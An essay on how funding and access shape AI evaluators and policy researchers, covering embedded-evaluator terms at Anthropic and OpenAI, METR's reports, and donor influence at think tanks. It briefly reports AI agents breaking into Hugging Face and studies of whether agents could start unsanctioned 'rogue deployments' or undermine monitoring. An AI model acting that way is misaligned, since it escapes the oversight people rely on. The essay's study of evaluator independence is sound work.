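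Testing a model just before or after its release misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still using a model internally, and that they depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose long before there was a final version to test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right. It means that evaluators most need access to developers' internal work, which they can't buy.

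Evaluators also need companies' goodwill. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that companies had given it non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal commitments from them. An evaluator in that position has no agreement to enforce if a company stops replying.

Access also limits what evaluators can say. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and should avoid blanket statements about them outside official communications. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret, according to the policy. Developers would share very little without such rules, but the rules also mean that the outsiders who know most about a developer are among the least free to talk about it.

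### Recording and pricing in-kind support

American accounting rules already require charities to report gifts of goods and services separately from cash and to explain how they valued them. An evaluator could publish a more detailed list, with each item's giver, quantity, market price, end date and any conditions, as well as the projects that would stop without it.

Suppose an evaluator has a cash budget of $4 million, none of it from developers, and receives the following support in a year. All the figures are invented.

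| Support | Quantity | Price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from developer A | 60 billion | $10 per million | $600,000 |
| Tokens from developer B | 20 billion | $10 per million | $200,000 |
| Desks at developer A | 6 for a year | $1,500 a month each | $108,000 |
| Laptops from developer A | 6 | $2,000 each | $12,000 |
| Developer A's unreleased model and internal documents | – | None on the market | Not priced |

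The evaluator's total support is $4.92 million. Donated tokens make up $800,000 of that, or 16%, and developer A supplies about 15% of the total through its tokens, desks and laptops. If the evaluator counted only cash, it would report both figures as zero.

The price of tokens is debatable. If large customers normally get a 50% discount, the tokens are worth $400,000, or about 9% of a smaller total. They may have cost the developers even less if the developers had spare computers. The evaluator should publish the quantity and list price so that readers can apply their own discount.

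Even the higher figure understates developer A's power. Suppose the evaluator spends $3 million on salaries and half its staff work on A's models. If A withdrew its support, staff paid a total of $1.5 million would have nothing to test. A foundation could provide cash to replace the computing credits and office space, but it couldn't replace access to the unreleased model. That access, the entry without a price, may therefore matter most, and the evaluator should describe it in words instead of leaving it out.

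### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has described frankly how its need for access affects its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in four steps:

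1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

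METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft to notify them, although it made minor edits in response to comments. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

However, a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the release of any non-public information. Readers see four names and can't tell whether a fifth company joined, read its private report and left. The company with the worst private report would have the most reason to leave, so the public report could be too reassuring even if every sentence in it were true. There is no evidence that any company left. METR could have resolved the doubt by publishing how many companies joined, without naming them.

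The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR stated at the top of the report that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. But METR itself decided what was important, and some details that supported its main claims were left out without a note. Listing what was redacted is more specific, takes a few lines and gives no secrets away. METR had done this for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Sato, who worked on that evaluation, listed redactions that included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

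METR says that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this dependence influenced the pilot. The dependence was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

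Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary editing, provided METR would also have cut an equally weak claim that flattered the company. The lack of comparisons between companies matters more, because a regulator would want to know which company had the worst monitoring. But no company wants to come last in a ranking it joined voluntarily, and METR might have had fewer than four participants if it had published a ranking.

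Negotiating each disclosure also takes work. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, whose writer had just run a process of this kind, objects that evaluators have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish.

There is also evidence that dependence hasn't silenced METR. METR used non-public material from Anthropic in its critical review of the company's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR reported several new vulnerabilities, and the next month OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Both developers kept working with METR after its criticism, but the findings concerned things they could fix, and neither finding is known to have delayed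 a launch.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, said that earlier that week Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

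Six METR employees received laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share it when the stakes justify that.

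METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction it considers excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms still let Anthropic withhold some evidence, but they make it hard to conceal that it has done so.

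Other evaluators have weaker terms. METR is the only one at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A company may reasonably want to see whether an evaluator can keep a secret before giving it more access. But SecureBio has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, because Anthropic will decide on its access after the review.

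Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and to have expertise, deep access and the freedom to publish. Its rule against operational dependence presumably means that an evaluator should be able to survive if its arrangement with Anthropic ends. Read literally, the rule would exclude any embedded evaluator, such as METR, whose team uses Anthropic's laptops, offices and models. METR could probably survive without the arrangement, though its work on Anthropic would suffer.

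Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners assumes that a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, rejects the comparison in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Bank examiners' agencies can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, while an embedded evaluator can only investigate and report. Hill thinks evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the company also picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

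Hill concedes that bank examiners have missed major failures and often grown too close to the banks. An evaluator without legal powers can still do some good. Albert Ziegler, whose team tests unreleased models at the security company XBOW, says in the same article that evaluators have no veto but can make sure a developer knows about a risk when it decides to release a model. METR can also tell the public, which Hill's compliance department could not.

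Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both could be right, because six people can make important discoveries without being able to vouch for what they didn't examine. METR would struggle to send many more, since six people at each of four developers would take up 24 of its 25 technical staff.

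The October terms don't settle Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. The Reuters report mentions no minimum period of access and no notice period.

### OpenAI and the other developers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI says it will share some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and models saved partway through training.

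*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing, devices and workspace, and must approve the staff. Transluce controls its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to redact "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this arrangement isn't comparable to employee-level access.

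"Non-public information" is far broader than Anthropic's categories, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. OpenAI could in principle leave readers with conclusions and hardly any evidence. As protection against this, Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

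Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them or their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but not simply because it looks bad. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential.

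The stricter limits concern conversations. Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further rule on publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

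Requiring confirmation is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken. Involving OpenAI in unplanned conversations is harder to defend, because an employee with a complaint about the company would probably keep quiet.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No minimum reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to internal risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods | Selected models, tests and documents |
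| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | Authorised staff only | No specific published term |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | That it disagrees | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Mowshowitz welcomes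 the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right on both counts, given Transluce's description of its own access.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it seems closer to consulting than to an independent check.

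The other large developers appear to have made fewer changes. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation, but none seems to have announced an embedded team by late November. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that developers still do much of their testing themselves.

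### Meta's 2020 election studies

In an earlier example of outsiders working closely with a company, Meta, then called Facebook, let academics study how its platforms affected people's politics during the 2020 US presidential election. The company invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project. When the first papers appeared in 2023, he wrote in *Science* that the research was trustworthy but was "independence by permission" and shouldn't be a model for later projects.

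The agreement protected the academics' conclusions quite well. The academics took no pay from Meta, though Meta covered the cost of the research. They registered their plans before analysing the data, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the papers. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but not because it disliked a result.

It did much less to protect their access to information. Only Meta's staff could handle users' raw data, and the academics relied on them to explain what data existed and how the systems worked. Wagner warned that outside researchers "don't know what they don't know", and that companies have little incentive to tell them everything.

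In one experiment, some Facebook users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the algorithm protected users from misinformation. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation after the 2020 US election, while the experiment was running. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than the usual feed would normally have shown. The experiment may have correctly measured the difference during those months, but readers could easily conclude too much about the algorithm in normal times.

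Meta controlled its product during the experiment, and AI developers control theirs too, so neither the final say over the text nor a registered plan can prevent this problem. If OpenAI tightened its monitoring during Transluce's six weeks and relaxed it afterwards, Transluce could write an accurate report about an unusual period. OpenAI might have good reasons for the change, as Meta may well have had. A contract should require the developer to log changes to the models, monitors and procedures under study, from some months before the visit until some months after.

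Anthropic has also let outsiders study its users' conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied a sample of about 250,000 conversations without receiving the raw transcripts. This protects users' privacy, as Meta's rules did, but it means the researchers have to trust the company's handling of the data.

### Terms that reduce the leverage

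A guaranteed period of access is probably the most useful term. An evaluator could ask for 12 months, with an extension to finish any report already begun. The developer could end access early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, and a neutral person would decide whether one had happened. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed, asks developers not to retaliate against unflattering findings and calls for funding to continue after such findings. A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce if the developer can let a six-week agreement expire. Tokens should come as a fixed allowance at the start, or a pooled fund could buy them. In the invented example, buying them would cost the fund up to $800,000 a year.

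Evaluators should also publish a record of what developers refuse to give them. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Every evaluator could do the same, but it needs to be in the contract, because confidentiality rules like METR's can otherwise prevent staff from mentioning what they lack. In a project with several developers, the record should include how many developers started and how many left. If a developer has a good reason for refusing a request, the record can include it.

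If several evaluators have the same access, a developer gains less by dismissing one of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to embed more than one organisation and let them say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has four assessors, but their tasks largely differ, so if it ended Transluce's access, no other assessor would be doing the same review. To avoid this, two evaluators would need to examine the same models with the same documents. The letter's signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would benefit from wider access, though this doesn't make the idea a bad one.

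Developers fairly object that more evaluators would mean more chances of a leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Two teams working on the developer's own machines would carry less risk than twenty working remotely. The shortage of experts may limit the number of evaluators more than the risk of leaks does.

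All these terms still depend on the developer agreeing to them, so a legal right of access would reduce its leverage the most. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It requires the largest online platforms to supply data for research into risks to society once a national regulator has vetted the project. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The EU's AI Act is narrower because researchers can't use it to demand access for their own studies. Only the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model under the Act, to evaluate it directly or through independent experts it appoints, and it can fine developers that refuse.

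A legal right would make evaluators depend on whoever vets them, and a government might favour researchers who share its views. It would also do little about the problem Wagner described. Even if a law forces a developer to hand over the documents that evaluators ask for, they will still rely on helpful employees to tell them which documents to request.

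## Donor influence on what researchers say in public

Even if a contract leaves publication entirely to the researchers, a funder can influence what they write by talking to them. A foundation's grant officer might comment on a draft, suggest a gentler tone, or mention that the board will discuss renewal next month. Researchers may also guess what a donor would dislike and leave it out. None of this will appear in the funding agreement, and often nobody records it elsewhere.

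### Legitimate influence and interference

A funder may choose which field to support, even though this can produce a selection effect. It may state its own views in public, including that a grantee is wrong. It may also decline to renew a grant because the work was poor or the funder's priorities have changed. But it interferes when it uses its money, or a grantee's fear of losing it, to change a finding, how the finding is worded or when it is published.

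Many acts could be either, depending on how the funder goes about them.

| What the funder does | Probably legitimate | Probably interference |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft | Points out a wrong date, on the same terms as other reviewers | Asks for a different conclusion without offering new evidence |
| Advises on tone | The researcher asked, and is free to ignore the advice | Nobody asked, and the advice only ever concerns one company |
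| Mentions renewal | Gives every grantee the same timetable | Brings it up while discussing a finding it dislikes |
| Objects after publication | Publishes a reply | Complains privately to the researcher's boss |
| Declines to renew | Gives a reason that it also applies to other grantees | Gives a reason that doesn't fit the grants it did renew |

Funders and researchers can judge a borderline comment by asking whether the funder would have made it about an equally weak passage that praised the company, and whether both sides would be happy to see it printed in an appendix. It also matters whether the researcher could ignore the comment without losing anything, but researchers usually can't know that. A funder can help by having somebody else decide on renewals and telling grantees so in writing.

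### Barry Lynn and New America

Barry Lynn ran the Open Markets programme at New America, a Washington think tank, until 2017. The programme studied monopolies and often criticised technology companies. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). Schmidt had also chaired New America's board.

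The trouble began in June 2016, when Lynn organised a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, describes an email that New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, sent Lynn a few days before the event. She wrote that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told him to "just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others". She also wanted talking points for explaining to Google why it hadn't had more notice. Lynn replied that the event was public and that his team didn't normally warn companies about its work.

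Warren had planned to give the speech at New America's annual conference in May, but Lynn had discouraged this because it might make senior people uncomfortable. There is no sign that Google asked him to make this concession. The Intercept learned of it only from Lynn's side of the emails.

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. The New York Times later reported that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter and that the statement had temporarily disappeared from New America's website. On 29 June, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She gave him two months to turn it into a separate organisation, on the terms that both sides would give a "common narrative" about the reasons and not disparage each other. Lynn took the story to the Times instead, and New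 America dismissed him on 30 August, the day the article appeared.

Lynn maintains that he lost his job because of Google's reaction. Sarah Miller, who worked with him, said in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) that Slaughter had told Lynn about a message from Schmidt. This evidence is third-hand, and Stanford CIS notes that both Slaughter and Schmidt denied that Schmidt's displeasure played any part in the decision. New America's managing editor told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that no funder had ever suggested withdrawing money over Open Markets.

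Slaughter said New America split with Lynn because he had behaved badly towards his colleagues. In a statement, New America (2017) blamed his "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". It added that Google had known Open Markets' position for more than ten years, which is a fair point. But New America's explanations were hard to reconcile. Its executive vice president told the Times that the split was "a mutual decision", as quoted by Progress Pond, while in its statement New America said it had terminated Lynn. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also objected that if Lynn's conduct was the problem, New America could have dismissed him and kept his team, but it had planned to send the whole team away with him.

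No published email shows Google asking for Lynn's removal. But even Slaughter's account reflects badly on New America. She wrote that Lynn had repeatedly broken New America's norms on "notice and cooperation" when one programme's work affected others. Her 2016 email suggests that his work affected the others mainly by putting their funding at risk. So Lynn's offence was, at least partly, failing to warn colleagues about work that a donor might dislike. A rule like that can make researchers cautious even if donors say nothing.

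Google's money was a modest part of New America's revenue. If New America received the $21 million evenly over its first 18 years, it got about $1.2 million a year, or 3% of its 2016 revenue of $38 million. The actual share in 2016 may have been higher. New America had no endowment and was forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets for 2017, so it could hardly afford to lose a donor.

In another case, Steve LeVine, a fellow at New America, was investigating a battery company called Sakti3 when its chief executive phoned Slaughter. The caller raised the idea of funding New America and complained about LeVine's reporting. Slaughter passed the objections to LeVine's editor, and later apologised to LeVine for interfering. The company was entitled to complain to the editor directly, but Slaughter should have declined to pass on a complaint that came with a possible donation.

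### The rules New America adopted

At a staff meeting after Lynn's dismissal, Slaughter said that New America couldn't follow the journalistic norm of never showing sources what you are writing. If staff knew that something "really bad" for a donor was coming, she thought basic courtesy required a "heads-up". *The Do-Not-Think Tank*, written for the Washington Examiner by a fellow who resigned over the affair, reports that 25 current and former fellows wrote to the board about donor influence.

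The board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people. Most of the employees he spoke to were confident of New America's independence and didn't think a funder had forced Lynn out. This is evidence in Slaughter's favour, though Lynn's team had already left, and some staff told Huggett that New America punished internal critics.

After Huggett's report and an internal review, New America began publishing how much each donor gave and for what purpose. It also set up a committee on "reputation and risk" and told donors more clearly that it would keep its editorial independence. But according to Cohen, it chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors about work they might dislike. The dispute had centred on that question, so researchers still had to guess whether they should give such warnings.

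New America's *Gift Guidelines* now say that supporters have no influence over the design, methods, analysis or findings of its research. New America refuses money offered in the expectation of such influence, and reviews its compliance every year. These are good rules, but New America was already quoting the promise about influence to the Times in August 2017, and it did not protect Lynn. The guidelines also reserve "personnel decisions" to New America, which stops a donor from dismissing a researcher but still lets a nervous chief executive do so. A stronger rule would protect researchers from their own managers, for instance by requiring the board to approve any dismissal that comes within a year of a donor's complaint.

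Outsiders may not hear about such cases. New America's severance packages include non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which few departing staff can afford to refuse.

### Does Coefficient Giving discourage criticism of developers?

Critics have made several charges against Coefficient Giving, mostly when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Elmore's charge is about whom it funds. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause in AI development, and that it lied to her to protect Anthropic. She cites no document or witness for that motive. The foundation's refusal didn't silence her, since other funders support her group, PauseAI US. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, nearly half of the $440,000 budget Elmore had projected for the year.

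Another critic, in a forum post, accused Open Philanthropy of trying to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI's risks bluntly to policymakers. The critic wrote that people around the foundation strongly emphasized "checking in" with others before saying anything. The critic named none of the projects, so outsiders can't check the claim, and acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might have thought the messengers too inexperienced. A member of its staff replied that people often asked for their opinion of a plan, and that they would say so if they thought it counterproductive. By both accounts, staff at a very large funder sometimes advised people against speaking or acting. The advice may have been good, but it is hard to ignore when it comes from someone who may decide on your next grant.

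Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, rejected the idea that the foundation wanted grantees to stay silent. He wrote in late 2024 that AI developers' safety precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticised the developers too rarely. Some readers seemed to doubt how common such criticism was, so he later posted a "convenience sample" of examples that a colleague had collected.

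The list had 32 links, 29 of them to posts on X. The others were an essay on Anthropic's research, an open letter on AI workers' right to warn the public, and an index that grades developers on safety, with several grantees among its graders. A commenter asked whether two of the people named, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect and Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, were grantees or staff. After a colleague rechecked, Muehlhauser agreed that the journalist was listed by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, and added that a second Future Perfect journalist was too. The commenter thought the Alignment Research Center had avoided Open Philanthropy's money. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would again if it needed the money, and the commenter accepted this.

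Excluding the two journalists, the list has 27 posts on X by 16 people, one of whom wrote six. Some of the 16 worked at Open Philanthropy. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, wrote two of the posts.

The list disproves the claim that nobody with Open Philanthropy's money dares to criticise a developer, but it can't show whether the money makes criticism rarer. Suppose 200 grantees and staff write about AI in public, so the 16 critics are 8% of them. If 8% of similar people with other funders also criticise developers, the money has no visible effect. If 24% do, it may well be discouraging criticism. The list also doesn't show how many of the critics had their grants renewed, or what anyone decided not to post.

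A proper test would compare grantees with similar researchers who have other funders, and count their criticisms of each developer separately, because criticism of OpenAI alone would be weak evidence about whether Open Philanthropy protects Anthropic from criticism. The foundation could also publish renewal rates for grantees who had criticised a developer and for those who hadn't. Even these figures wouldn't show how many researchers kept quiet to be safe.

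Criticising the foundation may be riskier than criticising a developer. A commenter in the same thread agreed that Open Philanthropy would work with its critics, but guessed that someone who publicly criticised Moskovitz or Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money, could lose a grant. Muehlhauser's list was about criticism of AI companies, so it didn't address this risk.

Some of the caution probably comes from fear of the developers. Elmore wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that several people had told her they were afraid to displease AI companies in case the companies stopped cooperating with their organisation or with the Alignment Research Center. Her account is second-hand, but it fits METR's later admission that its need for access affected its work.

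A funder can also push grantees towards criticising developers. Muehlhauser was defending grantees' freedom when he wrote that they criticised developers too rarely, but an applicant might reasonably conclude that the funder would welcome a harsh report. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes the foundation's chief executive as saying of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Funders are entitled to such opinions, but when they state them, they should add that a grantee who finds a developer's precautions adequate is just as likely to have their grant renewed.

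### How newsrooms keep donors out

Nonprofit newsrooms have the same problem because powerful people fund their investigations of other powerful people. Many use a "firewall" that separates decisions about coverage from the people who raise money. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts the standard wording of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an industry association, which gives funders "no right of review" over what the newsroom publishes. The Examination's *Policies* follow the same standard.

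A research group could build a similar firewall in five steps:

1. It chooses its subjects before it looks for money. According to Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, that newsroom takes no assignments or commissions from funders.
2. It decides who may talk to funders and about what. At Votebeat, which covers elections, reporters don't speak to funders, attend fundraising events or suggest possible donors, as its editor Jessica Huseman told Columbia Journalism Review.
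3. It tells every funder in writing that it won't show them drafts or discuss unpublished findings.
4. Before publishing a criticism, it puts the claims to whoever it criticises, and corrects any errors of fact.
5. It discloses relevant funding inside the article or report, where readers will see it.

Separating fundraising from the approval of reports is hard for a small research group. In a group of four, the director probably does both. Keeping funders' staff out of the review process can also have a drawback, because they may be experts whose comments would improve the work. A small group can still keep its junior researchers out of fundraising and ask a board member to settle any disagreement about a finding that affects a donor.

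Not everyone in journalism thinks the danger is serious. The communications director of the Institute for Nonprofit News told Columbia Journalism Review that people had raised the same concern about advertisers, and that the industry had been dealing with it for years. But a newspaper with hundreds of advertisers can risk annoying one of them, which is harder for a group that depends on a single foundation.

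### Outlets that report on their own funders

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for fellows to work in newsrooms and also publishes Transformer. Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, according to Protos, and Bass accuses it of spreading fear of AI to benefit Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports Tarbell's reply that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Report for America runs a similar scheme, and its *Fundraising Guidelines* leave every publishing decision to the host newsroom. These rules keep donors away from the articles, but the choice of fellows could still favor certain views. Tarbell says it doesn't select for ideology.

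Failing to disclose funding in time can lead to disputes, as happened at NBC News. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about a story by a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI objected to the story's funding because Tarbell gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI's dangers and was named in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI was right to want one, and NBC could have avoided the complaint by asking Tarbell for its donor list before publication.

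Transformer's funders have no say in which stories it covers and don't review them, and it discloses the relationship whenever it writes about a funder or interviews a funder's staff. In its article on Anthropic employees' donations, Transformer disclosed its ties to Coefficient, Longview, and even Jeff Kaufman, an individual Tarbell donor. It also printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, which an editor anxious to please Coefficient could have left out. This is some evidence of independence, but an original investigation of Coefficient's grants would be better evidence, because Elmore had already made her accusation in public.

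Taken literally, the disclosure rule doesn't require Transformer to mention Coefficient in a story about Anthropic that involves nobody from Coefficient, even though Coefficient's main backer put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Transformer bans its staff from owning shares in companies it covers, and it could take similar care with its funders' holdings by disclosing any large stake they have in the company a story is about.

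### Showing drafts for factual correction

Transformer doesn't send drafts to the people it quotes. It may check a quotation or a technical detail with them, but it considers only factual corrections. When it criticises a person or company, it always puts the claims to them beforehand and reports their response fairly.

This gives the subject advance warning, which Slaughter wanted to give donors as a courtesy. Transformer, however, warns everyone it criticises, whether or not they pay it, and shows them the claims rather than the article. A research group that gives Google two weeks' warning of a critical report because Google is a donor should give Amazon the same notice before criticising it, even if Amazon is not a donor.

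Researchers often need to show someone a full draft, because an expert can't check a technical argument from a list of claims. They can keep this fair by sending the draft to several reviewers at once, with the same deadline, and asking for written comments. They should then name the reviewers. Carlsmith (2025) disclosed near the top of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. He had more reason than most to consult them because he was changing employers, and readers could take the consultation into account. A fuller note would also list what the reviewers asked for and what the writer changed.

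### A funder asks to see a critical draft

Suppose a policy group gets $900,000 of its $1.5 million budget from a foundation that holds $500 million of a listed developer's shares. The group has written a report saying the developer broke a promise to test its models before using them internally. The report calls this "reckless". Ten days before publication, the foundation's grant officer hears about the report and asks for a copy. The grant is up for renewal in four months.

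The officer may only be curious, but the foundation has a large financial stake in the developer. If the report lowered the developer's share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $5 million on paper, more than five times what it gives the group each year. Few policy reports move a share price that much, but readers who later learned that the foundation had seen the draft would still wonder what it had asked the group to change.

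The best reply is a polite refusal, such as "We don't show drafts to funders, but we'll send you the report when we publish it." Refusing is much easier if the group told the foundation about its policy when it accepted the grant, because the officer then has no reason to take it personally. The group can add that refusing also protects the foundation, because someone who holds shares in a listed company may not want unpublished information that could affect the price, since any later sale would look suspicious.

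If the report mentions the foundation, perhaps to disclose its shareholding, the group can ask the foundation to check those sentences for accuracy. Everyone else named in the report should get the same chance. The developer should receive the claims about its testing, with enough time to answer them. The foundation shouldn't receive those claims, because it has no first-hand knowledge of the tests.

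The group could share the whole draft with someone at the foundation only if it always sends drafts to outside experts and that person has expertise the other reviewers lack. The person should review the draft on the same terms as the others. The group should then tell readers that the foundation saw the draft and holds shares in the developer, and what changes the foundation asked for. Given the size of the holding, the group would do better to find another expert.

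The group shouldn't send a copy privately and ask for "any thoughts". It also shouldn't postpone the report until after the renewal, even if nobody has asked it to, because the publication date would then depend on the grant.

The foundation may comment on the draft anyway, perhaps after getting it from someone else. If an officer at the foundation writes that a test took place on 3 March, not 13 March, the group should check its documents and correct any mistake. If the officer thinks "reckless" is too strong, the group can ask whether it would use the same word about a rival in which the foundation owned no shares. Someone who doesn't raise money for the group should decide whether to change the word. If the officer says the timing is awkward because a board meeting is coming up, the group should record the comment, tell its own board and publish on the planned day.

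The officer may not have meant the last remark as a threat. The group can ask whether the report will affect the renewal, and a well-run foundation will reply in writing that it won't. If the foundation declines to renew, the group can compare the stated reason with the grants the foundation renewed that year.

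## Dependence on one funder and the end of support

Most of a funder's power over researchers comes from deciding whether to award the next grant. The longer the researchers could keep working without that money, the less power the funder has.

### How long a group could last

The research group in the earlier example has a $4 million budget, $1 million in reserves and a foundation that supplies 40% of its income. If the foundation left without notice, the group would run out of reserves in under eight months, assuming it didn't cut spending or find a new donor. Better terms would give it more time.

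| Terms | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| No notice | 7.5 |
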